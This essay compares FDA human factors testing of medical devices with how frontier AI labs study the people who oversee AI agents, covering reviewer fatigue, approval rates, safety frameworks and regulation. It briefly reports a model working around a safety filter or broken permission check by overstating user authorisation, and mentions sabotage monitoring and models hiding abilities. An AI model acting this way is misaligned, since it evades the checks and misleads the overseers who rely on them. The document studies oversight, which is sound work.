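The FDA supports its figure with a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same piece of software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from these participants and counted how many of the known problems each sample found. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. These percentages leave out any rare problem that none of the 60 people ran into. The FDA warns that users, devices and problems vary too much for any formula to give the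 correct sample size.

A test can miss problems that affect only some users. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, and participants behave independently, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* participants is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test with 15 people therefore has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9^15) of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users.

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing the problem among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
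|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

By the same formula, if the true failure rate were 18%, all 15 participants would still succeed about 5% of the time. A test with no failures among 15 people therefore rules out only failure rates above about 18%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, a manufacturer would need 299 participants with no failures. According to National Academies slides on the FDA's reasoning, studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would similarly need an estimated hundreds or thousands of people.

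The validation test can find design faults, especially common ones, but it cannot estimate how often people will make a mistake. If nurses made an error in 1% of infusion setups, a test with 15 nurses, each setting up one infusion, would most likely produce no errors, yet a hospital that sets up 1,000 infusions a week would have about ten a week. The FDA doesn't use the test to estimate error rates and sets no numerical pass mark. If one nurse out of 15 programs ten times the right dose, the manufacturer has to find out what led her to do it, whether or not the true rate is close to one in 15.

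### The power to hold up a product

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and the rules that are binding are more general. The agency's quality management regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard that makes usability one of the requirements a design has to meet. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, explains that no device is automatically exempt from human factors work or automatically required to undergo it.

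Human factors specialists get much of their power from the review before a product goes on sale. FDA reviewers can ask for more information, and a manufacturer that cannot supply it may wait months to sell its product. A specialist inside the company can therefore argue that a poor test result will delay the launch, and managers are likely to take that seriously even if they doubt that the fault found in the test matters.

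If participants make serious errors, the FDA doesn't accept a promise of better instructions or more training without data showing that the change works. The manufacturer also can't put off correcting a harmful, fixable design flaw until the next version.

Lenz (2026) writes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that, until recently, manufacturers often found it unclear which devices needed a test. The companion guidance, which the FDA issued in May 2026 and began to apply on 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories. One is for changes that do not affect how people use the device, and requires only a short summary. Fiala and Maiorana illustrate the other two with an implantable infusion pump. If the manufacturer enlarges the drug reservoir but leaves the programming alone, it can explain in writing why no new test is necessary. If it replaces the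 monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new menus, it has to submit a full report with a new validation test.

The manufacturer is the first to judge where its product belongs, and Fiala and Maiorana acknowledge that one of the decisions involves a lot of discretion. Small changes could therefore add up without a new test, as they did with MCAS.

It is hard to say how many injuries this system has prevented. The FDA began inspecting pump manufacturers in November 2011 and visited all 20 registered at the time. The FDA's web page *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports better inspection findings and says that firms were correcting problems. It gives no before-and-after figures for injuries or deaths, so the evidence that manufacturers changed how they work is stronger than the evidence that fewer patients were harmed.

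### Where the process falls short

The FDA's guidance acknowledges several weaknesses in validation testing. The test comes at the end of development, when changes cost the most. A manufacturer that skipped the early tests may discover basic faults at this point and have to redesign the product and test it again, which in effect makes the validation test an expensive formative evaluation. Manufacturers may be tempted to explain the failures away instead. The FDA lets them classify an error as a "test artifact" if unrealistic test conditions caused it, but warns that many such explanations may mean the test itself was unrealistic.

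Simulations also leave things out. Participants know somebody is watching and may be unusually careful. A short session can't easily reproduce the end of a night shift or the hundredth false alarm. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a user ignored a genuine warning that a device was overheating because it had given so many false ones. A test that sounded only the genuine alarm would probably have missed this. The FDA recommends testing in actual use when a simulation isn't good enough, and gives the example of a home dialysis machine, which people may handle differently at home than in a conference room. But manufacturers can't deliberately expose patients to a dangerous failure to see whether a nurse notices, so the most serious situations usually have to be simulated.

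Manufacturers may also add a warning where they should have changed the design. For the ignored overheating alarm, the suggested fixes in the FDA's example are reducing the number of false alarms, emphasising the warning in the manual and covering it in training. Late in a project, the last two are much cheaper than the first. Requiring test data for a new warning helps, but participants who read the warning an hour before the test may follow it then and forget it six months later.

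## How much human factors work do frontier AI labs do?

Frontier AI labs have no equivalent of the FDA's review, so outsiders have to rely on published safety policies, system cards (long reports on a new model's abilities, risks and test results), job postings and research. These sources are fairly good evidence of what a lab has promised to do, but much poorer evidence of who works there.

### Safety frameworks

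A lab's safety framework sets out which severe dangers the lab looks for and how it will respond. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is 21 pages long and doesn't mention human factors, workload, vigilance or automation bias. It also doesn't call for any test of human reviewers.

The policy nevertheless covers work that is likely to involve people. To prevent sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic recommends measures that include code review and monitoring of how AI behaves inside the company. A reviewer who approves changes too quickly would make code review less effective. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Someone presumably has to decide how to respond to what the AI finds, but the policy doesn't cover how many alerts that person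 can handle.

Anthropic does set a performance standard for another safeguard. It wants its internal red team, the staff who test its safeguards by attacking them, to be better at finding potential jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) than all its bug bounty participants combined. A comparable goal for reviewers might be to catch a given share of planted sabotage attempts.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must discuss in it how effective its safeguards are. Results from testing the people who review alerts would fit there. Outsiders who review the report must have expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and tendencies, but they don't need any in human performance. They are well placed to ask whether a model hid its abilities during a test, but may not think to ask how many alerts the person sorting them had already read that day.

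The other two labs' frameworks also start from what models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could bring new risks of severe harm, and in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, begins by identifying capability levels that call for action. This approach allows tests of reviewers but doesn't naturally lead to them, because a capability threshold prompts a lab to test the model. A list of critical tasks would prompt it to test the people as well.

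### A system card and its crowd workers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, but no heading in its table of contents refers to a test of human reviewers. The headings do include tests of the model's honesty, its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and its apparent welfare. They also include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, the part of the card on whether the model behaves as intended.

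The card also reports that Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found cases where it worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. The vigilance decrement is a concern when signals are this rare. The figure counts only the cases found, so it doesn't show how many the monitoring, or anyone checking its alerts, missed.

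A short section covers the crowd workers who compare answers and test safety for Anthropic through outside platforms. It discusses fair pay and wellness standards, so it addresses well-being but not performance, the other half of ergonomics.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, or around 2,700 each. If tiredness or a confusing screen led to a wrong judgement in only 1% of those exchanges, there would be about 1.3 million wrong judgements.

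### What the job postings ask for

Job postings give a rough idea of the skills a lab thinks it needs. The duties in OpenAI's posting for *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* include building systems for monitoring an agent's actions and for "human-in-the-loop control", in which a person helps control the system. OpenAI looks for strong hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models. It also lists reinforcement learning and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors. It doesn't list experience running studies with human participants.

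OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* role is closer to human factors engineering. The person hired will measure and reduce missed harmful actions, unnecessary blocks, "approval burden" and delays. A human factors engineer would recognise these as misses, false alarms and workload. But OpenAI asks for strong instincts about computer systems or security. Someone with that background might be very good at preventing an agent from leaking data, yet measure approval burden by counting prompts, even though some prompts take far more thought than others.

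OpenAI asks applicants for its *Researcher, Safety Oversight* role to have a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field and at least four years of experience in AI safety. It lists human-AI collaboration as one relevant area. It mentions the same area for its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role, and asks applicants for its *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* role to have experience of interdisciplinary research.

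OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI* posting, now closed, was the most open to people from other fields. OpenAI welcomed an interest or background in cognitive science, human-computer interaction or the social sciences, alongside strong machine learning skills. The team's work included interfaces that help people supervise and control AI in complex situations. But several duties involved predicting people's preferences, behaviour and satisfaction, which is closer to user experience research than to measuring whether a supervisor catches a mistake.

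Anthropic's postings have a similar emphasis. It wants research engineers on its Alignment Science team to build and run machine learning experiments. It describes a safeguards research job as being at the "intersection of applied ML research and engineering". One duty of that job is to simulate realistic user behaviour, and a human factors engineer would probably want to check the simulations against real users.

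None of OpenAI's postings for Alignment Oversight, Agent Safety, Safety Oversight or Human-Centered AI mentions human factors engineering. This is weak evidence about staffing, because a posting describes a vacancy rather than the existing team, and OpenAI presents most of the qualifications as signs that a candidate "might thrive", not as strict requirements. The sample is also too small to show that no lab has ever advertised for a human factors engineer on a safety team.

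### Similar work under other names

Job titles can hide relevant training. In *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers (2024) introduced herself as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment team. Her background is in cognitive science. Her team was studying how an AI assistant could help raters check facts without making them too trusting or too sceptical, which she called "a human-AI interaction problem". This is a study of trust calibration, but anyone searching the lab's work for "human factors" would miss it.

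Anthropic has redesigned a task because of how people behave. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes approval fatigue in tasks that need dozens of actions. The company responded with Plan Mode, in which Claude presents its whole plan and the user can edit or approve it before work begins. A human factors engineer might have proposed the same change, but would also have wanted to test it, because Anthropic's stated reason is only that users tend to prefer exercising judgement over the overall strategy. Users do reject plans far more often than single actions, but a plan that looks sensible can still lead to a dangerous command ten steps later.

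Anthropic also let three outside research groups, including the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in the content.

### The agent autonomy study

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Claude. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns.

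Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, with a headline that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt 91% of turns.

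Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

A selection effect is also possible. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The averages also don't show whether the users who auto-approve are the same ones who interrupt. If they are different people, some agents may be working with hardly any supervision.

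People supervised agents less on difficult work. For customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single steps such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. These are upper estimates, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million calls.

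Claude Code users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude stopped to ask questions roughly twice as often. In effect, the agent now partly decides when a person should look. This can work when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

The study also reports that between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help or, more worryingly, because they had stopped checking its work. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and a program that works can still contain a security hole nobody has noticed.

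### Why logs can't show whether people interrupt at the right moment

A log records that a user interrupted the agent, but a researcher also has to know which turns were dangerous to judge whether the user was right to interrupt. The researcher can then calculate a hit rate, the share of dangerous turns the user interrupts, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless turns the user interrupts. Suppose two users each supervise 1,000 turns, ten of which are dangerous, and each interrupts 90 times.

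| | Dangerous turns stopped | Harmless turns stopped | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Interruption rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 9 of 10 | 81 of 990 | 90% | 8.2% | 9% |
| User B | 1 of 10 | 89 of 990 | 10% | 9.0% | 9% |

Both users have the same interruption rate in the log, although User A stops nearly every dangerous turn and User B does little better than someone who interrupts at random. Turns without an interruption are just as ambiguous, because the user may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have been away from the screen.

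Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the categories Anthropic lists is about stopping a harmful action, but the list leaves out about a third of the interruptions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they could check Claude's labels only against internal data.

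Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A sample that large makes estimates of what users do more precise, but it doesn't show which actions they should have stopped. If researchers plant dangerous actions themselves, they know which ones people should stop and can count how many people catch them, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 people.

In the autonomy study, Anthropic also argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people supervise agents. It says that requiring a person to approve every action, for instance, could create friction without making anything safer. The company would rather regulators focus on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but its argument is reasonable because people readily approve routine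 requests. The argument is also compatible with mandatory tests like the FDA's, which let the manufacturer decide how to lay out a pump's screen.

### The National Academies workshop

Staff from the labs have discussed these problems in public. In June 2024 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on human and organisational factors in managing AI risk. Their *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) summarises a session with speakers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of AI evaluations which found that most examine the model in isolation. She cited aerospace safety engineering as a better example, and suggested user tests and laboratory studies of how people interact with AI. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said she had found in her own work that involving people can make safety evaluations more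 valid.

Speakers also gave reasons such studies are uncommon. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford cited the cost of complex assessments.

The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) covers another session, with people from other industries. David Bates of Harvard, speaking about medicine, worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Missy Cummings of George Mason University described a case in which people could oversee self-driving cars but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash.

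Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the workshop about a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff lost the breaks those calls had given them, and their stress and anxiety rose. Something similar could happen to users of coding agents, now that automated checks handle more routine requests and leave people with the difficult ones.

The workshop shows that at least some people at the labs knew about the problem by mid-2024. But the proceedings only record what individual speakers said, and no lab has to act on it.

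### Specialists, studies and requirements

Critics of the labs could be claiming that they employ few human factors specialists, that they publish few of the studies such specialists would run, or that no set stage of their development process requires either. The evidence is weakest for the first claim. The labs' job postings lean towards machine learning and security, but nobody can use them to count the cognitive scientists or human factors engineers a lab employs. Staffing figures from the labs would settle the question.

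Whether frontier labs have done few human factors studies depends on what counts as one. Anthropic has published a good deal about what people do with agents. Studies that measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes seem much rarer, although labs may run some without publishing the results. A few new papers could quickly make this claim out of date.

The lack of a fixed requirement is the best-supported explanation, at least in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's policy specifies when risk reports are due, who approves them and what outside reviewers must know, but it doesn't require evidence at any stage about how well human reviewers perform. The Patriot programme's experience suggests that hiring more specialists wouldn't necessarily change that. But a lab that had to report its reviewers' hit rate before each release would need people who know how to measure it, whatever their job titles.

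## Why did AI safety develop with so few human factors specialists?

In 2023, the human factors researchers Salmon, Baber and colleagues wrote in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* that there was "little evidence" of their discipline influencing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems in as many areas as a person can. Six explanations for this are plausible, and more than one can be true. They can be tested roughly, because each implies a different pattern of where specialists are common and where they are rare.

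### No regulator or buyer demands the work

If companies do human factors work mainly because an outside body requires it, specialists should be common where such a body can hold back a product and rare elsewhere. Defence, aviation and medical devices fit this pattern. Frontier AI also fits if the law does not cover human reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering them.

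Under the current text of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

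A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose falls within a sensitive area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings (Annex III). The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify. A general-purpose coding agent and the software a lab uses to monitor its own models probably don't. Article 14 would apply to a company that builds an exam-marking tool on top of a lab's model, but not to most of the oversight jobs at the labs themselves.

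The article also doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

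The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time.

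Even after 2027, a provider may be able to comply without testing any overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause on automation bias as a duty only to tell users that the bias exists. The FDA ranks written warnings among the weakest ways to deal with a hazard. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong party, or at least only one of two. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls how many cases each person reviews, how tired they get and whether anyone holds them accountable for mistakes. Article 26 of the Act requires that organisation to assign competent people, but not to make them aware of automation bias.

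Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine, a court would need to know the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for many of these decisions. A test with planted errors would avoid that problem.

One paragraph of Article 14 does prescribe how people should check a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Suppose each would accept a false match 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would accept it only 4% of the time. But if both trust the system for the same reasons, the figure could be close to 20%. The Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the errors are independent.

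*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes the broader complaint that the Act assumes human oversight works without offering evidence or clearly defining the requirements. It adds that the EU's code of practice doesn't define them either. This is true, but the code covers general-purpose models, and the unfinished standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 14.

### The code of practice and California's SB 53

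The code matters more to the frontier labs. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which its drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter covers models and "not AI systems". It lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk, but none of its eight examples of safety mitigations mentions a human reviewer, and it has no provision for testing one.

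A generous reading of the code could still lead to such a test. Companies that sign it have to check whether their mitigations work, and the checks must be more thorough when the case for releasing a model relies more on those mitigations. A lab that argued its model was safe because staff review its actions would arguably have to show that the staff catch the dangerous ones. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives the labs' reports, could adopt this reading without amending the code.

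California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle ten topics. These include the use of outside parties to assess whether mitigations work and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law doesn't require developers to address the risk that a reviewer misses something the model made no attempt to hide.

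SB 53 also counts certain cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight", but it doesn't define the phrase. It is unclear whether oversight would be meaningful if a user approved the harmful command along with 200 harmless ones and read none of them.

So none of the three texts requires a test of human overseers, as the first explanation predicts. Buyers such as hospitals and banks could make up for this by asking AI suppliers for reviewers' hit rates, much as the Pentagon asks contractors for task analyses. Article 26 may eventually give some buyers a reason to ask.

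But the absence of a legal duty can't explain why labs' safety work concentrated on models and largely neglected reviewers, because labs did a great deal of that work before any law required it. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Patriot's history also suggests that a legal duty isn't enough, since two decades of MANPRINT work missed the main problem.

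### The field treats the model as the thing to make safe

If the second explanation is right, labs' voluntary work would involve extensive model testing, and their research would include people mainly as a source of training data or as potential misusers.

The labs' frameworks start from what models can do, and the review that Weidinger described found the same emphasis in most AI evaluations. The EU code lists "human uplift studies" among its methods. These are experiments that usually measure how much a model helps human participants do something dangerous. Labs therefore know how to recruit people and measure what they do with a model, and they could use the same skills to find out how often people catch its mistakes.

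The focus on models dates back to at least 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper published that year by researchers from Google, OpenAI and universities, included human oversight among its five problems. But it mainly asked how an AI system could learn well when people have time to judge only a small part of what it does. A human factors engineer would have added that human judgement is also unreliable and gets worse in predictable ways when people are bored or rushed.

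Safety engineers from older industries start from the whole system. Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of the best known, has argued for decades that safety is a property of a system, and that parts that each work as designed can still be dangerous together. In the Patriot shootings, the software's mistake killed people because of how it combined with the firing rules and the crews' training. For an AI agent, the system includes the model, the permission prompt, the user and the user's deadline. Testing the model alone can't show whether that combination is safe.

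*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describes the gap between the fields from the experience of an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and now writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building smarter-than-human AI. In oil and gas, engineers estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, usually with years or decades of data and detailed causal models. The engineer writes that frontier labs have benchmarks instead, and that machine learning "is not a mature industry" because until recently its products weren't dangerous enough to need careful risk assessment.

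The engineer distinguishes evident failures, which show up in normal operation like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden failures, which don't, like a flat spare in the boot. The engineer applies this distinction to models that learn to conceal bad behaviour, but it applies at least as well to tired reviewers. Someone who approves everything without reading looks exactly like a careful reviewer until a dangerous request arrives. Refineries have to test the valves they rarely use because a fault in one would also stay hidden until the valve was needed.

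The engineer comes from an industry full of operators and control rooms, but focused on the model when writing about AI and didn't discuss reviewers, which mildly supports the second explanation. The engineer also gives the labs a partial defence, saying that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people, because nobody has data on such systems. That is a good reason to doubt a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction, but it doesn't apply to how many alerts a person can read properly in an hour, which researchers can measure now.

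Bridgers's work with raters and OpenAI's interest in "approval burden" are among the exceptions to the focus on models. The EU code also calls for companies to consider the software around a model. The main weakness of the second explanation, though, is that it nearly restates the puzzle. If AI safety researchers didn't study reviewers because they were studying models, it is still unclear why nobody corrected them.

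### A general-purpose product has no fixed user, task or setting

The FDA's human factors process begins with a description of who will use a device, for what and where. Nobody can write that description for a chatbot that helps a child with fractions and a chemist with a grant application. If this kept human factors out of AI safety, the discipline should be missing from work on general-purpose products but present wherever a lab knows who will do a task and what the task is.

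The first half of the prediction holds up reasonably well. The AI Act sorts AI systems into risk classes largely by their purpose, and it has trouble with general-purpose products. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that specifying measures against automation bias in advance for every possible use could miss important context. Tony Carden, an ergonomist at the workplace safety regulator in the Australian state of Victoria and one of Salmon's co-authors, adds that each new ability an AI system gains can create new risks when the system interacts with the people and organisations around it. An analysis from last year may therefore leave out the most dangerous use.

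The oversight jobs at a lab are far more specific than the product. The people who sort alerts work for one company and use one set of screens, and their managers know how many alerts they receive. Raters get written instructions and a time limit. Even someone answering a permission prompt has a narrow range of possible answers. An analyst could do a task analysis of any of these jobs, yet the labs' published documents contain little sign that anyone has done so.

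Approving an agent's actions is the hardest case for an analyst, because the users range from professional programmers to people who can't read the command on the screen, and the commands are open-ended. Medical device makers have a version of this problem and deal with it by testing each group of users separately. The variety of uses makes a complete analysis impossible, but a lab could still do a partial one, beginning with the actions that would do the most damage, such as deleting a database or sending out a password, and the two or three groups of users who see those actions most often.

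### Models ship faster than human factors studies finish

The fourth explanation is that labs would like to run these studies but can't finish them before the next model arrives. If that's right, we should see plenty of human factors work on the parts that stay the same between models, and little on the parts that change.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from human factors researchers. Scott McLean of the University of the Sunshine Coast, another of Salmon's co-authors, admits that most of the discipline's methods give a static picture of a system and often take a long time to carry out, especially those that cover a whole organisation. He thinks they need to become more dynamic and use more computer simulation. Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida is more pessimistic. The discipline often works through professional design standards, which take years to agree, and he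 expects AI to develop too quickly for them to have much effect. The missing European standards lend his view some support.

The labs work to a tight timetable. Under the EU code, a company must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most model evaluations. A study that takes a year to design, run and publish would describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

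However, much human factors work is quicker than that. A team can run a small formative test in a week. Larger experiments may be feasible too, since even a test large enough to show that people miss fewer than 1% of dangerous requests would need only a small fraction of Anthropic's crowd workers. Recruiting experienced software engineers would take longer and cost more, but 20 business days isn't an absurd target for a simple approval test.

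People also change much more slowly than models do. The vigilance decrement doesn't depend on the model version, and a finding about how many requests a person can read before they stop paying attention should remain valid for several releases. If the pace of releases were the main obstacle, labs would have concentrated on these lasting questions, and there isn't much sign that they did. Pace is a better excuse for leaving out long studies, such as one that follows the same users for six months to see when their habits form. Such a study can't fit between two releases, but a lab could run it alongside them.

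### The discipline came late or doubted the premise

The fifth explanation is that human factors researchers held back from working on advanced AI, which would make their discipline partly responsible, along with the labs and governments discussed so far. If so, the discipline's journals should contain little early work on advanced AI, its leading researchers should disagree about whether the subject deserved their time, and their involvement should grow once they changed their minds.

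The paper by Salmon and colleagues is the best place to look. Ten researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, with experience in fields such as transport, defence and healthcare, independently answered the same three questions. These were what the main risks of AGI are, which human factors concepts matter most in developing and using it, and how the discipline can help make it safe, ethical and usable. The guideline was 500 words for all three answers combined. The paper prints the answers in full, with only minor corrections, so readers can see where the researchers disagree.

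These researchers judged from their knowledge of the field that human factors had little influence. They didn't survey the labs or count staff. They are also advocates, who conclude that developers should involve more people like them. But researchers who want influence have no obvious reason to understate how much they already have, and several of them blame their own discipline.

Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo worried that "we are already behind and not part of the conversation". She warned her colleagues not to wait for AI developers to ask for help, because the developers would find their own answers. She wanted human factors students to take machine learning courses, and researchers to publish in computer science journals as well as their own. Paul Salmon, the lead author, felt that people in AI safety don't fully understand what human factors does or could do, and that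 its specialists wouldn't solve this by talking to each other. Missy Cummings called for a group of people trained equally in both fields.

The ten disagreed about whether AGI would arrive, and so about whether their field was late in preparing for it. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University rejected the idea that AGI is possible and saw pursuing it as a distraction from narrow AI that does dull or dangerous work. Cummings was more concerned that people believed AGI had already arrived or soon would. She described ChatGPT as an "unquestionably narrow application" and thought the danger lay in people trusting it too much. Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton cited predictions that ranged from 50 to 100 years to never. McLean had been sceptical, but after seeing the new chatbots he thought AGI might be possible, though still a long way off. Salmon and his colleague Gemma Read took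 the possibility of AGI seriously enough to worry about human extinction.

A researcher who expects AGI in 75 years has little reason to move to a lab that is trying to build it in ten. Such doubts may also have made the discipline less welcome at the labs, where most staff had bet their careers on the opposite view, although the paper contains no direct evidence of this.

Human factors researchers had relevant knowledge about automation decades before anyone needed to approve a coding agent's commands. Stanton cites Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which explained in 1983 how automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts and less practice at them. But the researchers were late in applying this knowledge to frontier AI systems and in sharing it with the people building those systems.

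Cummings's description of a narrow application has become out of date since 2023, because general-purpose models now write software, search logs for signs of sabotage and review other models' work. Whether AGI is possible also matters less to human factors now, since an engineer who approves a hundred requests a day needs a better interface regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence.

Contact between the fields has also increased. Cummings took part in the 2024 National Academies workshop along with staff from the labs, and Gaube and colleagues have since written about how to make human oversight of AI effective. Salmon had hoped for more. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he thought a pause would give his discipline time to join in, but the labs didn't pause.

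### Labs expect AI to take over oversight

Labs may see little reason to work for two years on improving a human reviewer's performance if they expect a model to do the job by then. If so, they would be likely to invest heavily in automated monitors, treat human review as temporary and lose interest in it as models improve.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code and OpenAI's recruitment for scalable oversight are both consistent with an expectation that models will do more of the work of overseeing other models. The EU code calls for companies to report how they use models this way, but has no comparable provision about human overseers. Some people in human factors share the expectation. Read suggested in the 2023 paper that many of the discipline's traditional concepts could become redundant, because people might be unable to monitor a superintelligent system directly and the system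 might design its own interfaces.

The expectation that AI will take over review can explain why a lab wouldn't start a human factors team in 2026, but it works less well for 2018. Labs relied on human raters for years before any model could reliably check another model's work, and AI safety's habits formed during those years. Human review also hasn't disappeared, since Anthropic still tells people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The explanation depends only on people at the labs expecting AI to take over, as many seem to, and not on whether AI reviewers deserve the trust that labs place in them.

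### What robotaxi developers did

Like frontier AI companies, robotaxi companies build AI that changes every few weeks and is meant to replace a human. They learned early how supervising this AI affects people.

Around 2013, Google let employees try a car that drove itself on motorways but needed them to take over when necessary. John Krafcik, who later ran the self-driving unit as Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones. They had lost track of what was happening on the road, so they would have struggled to take over. The company dropped the idea and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

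Uber learned the same thing after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate way to deal with their growing complacency, a problem closely related to approval fatigue.

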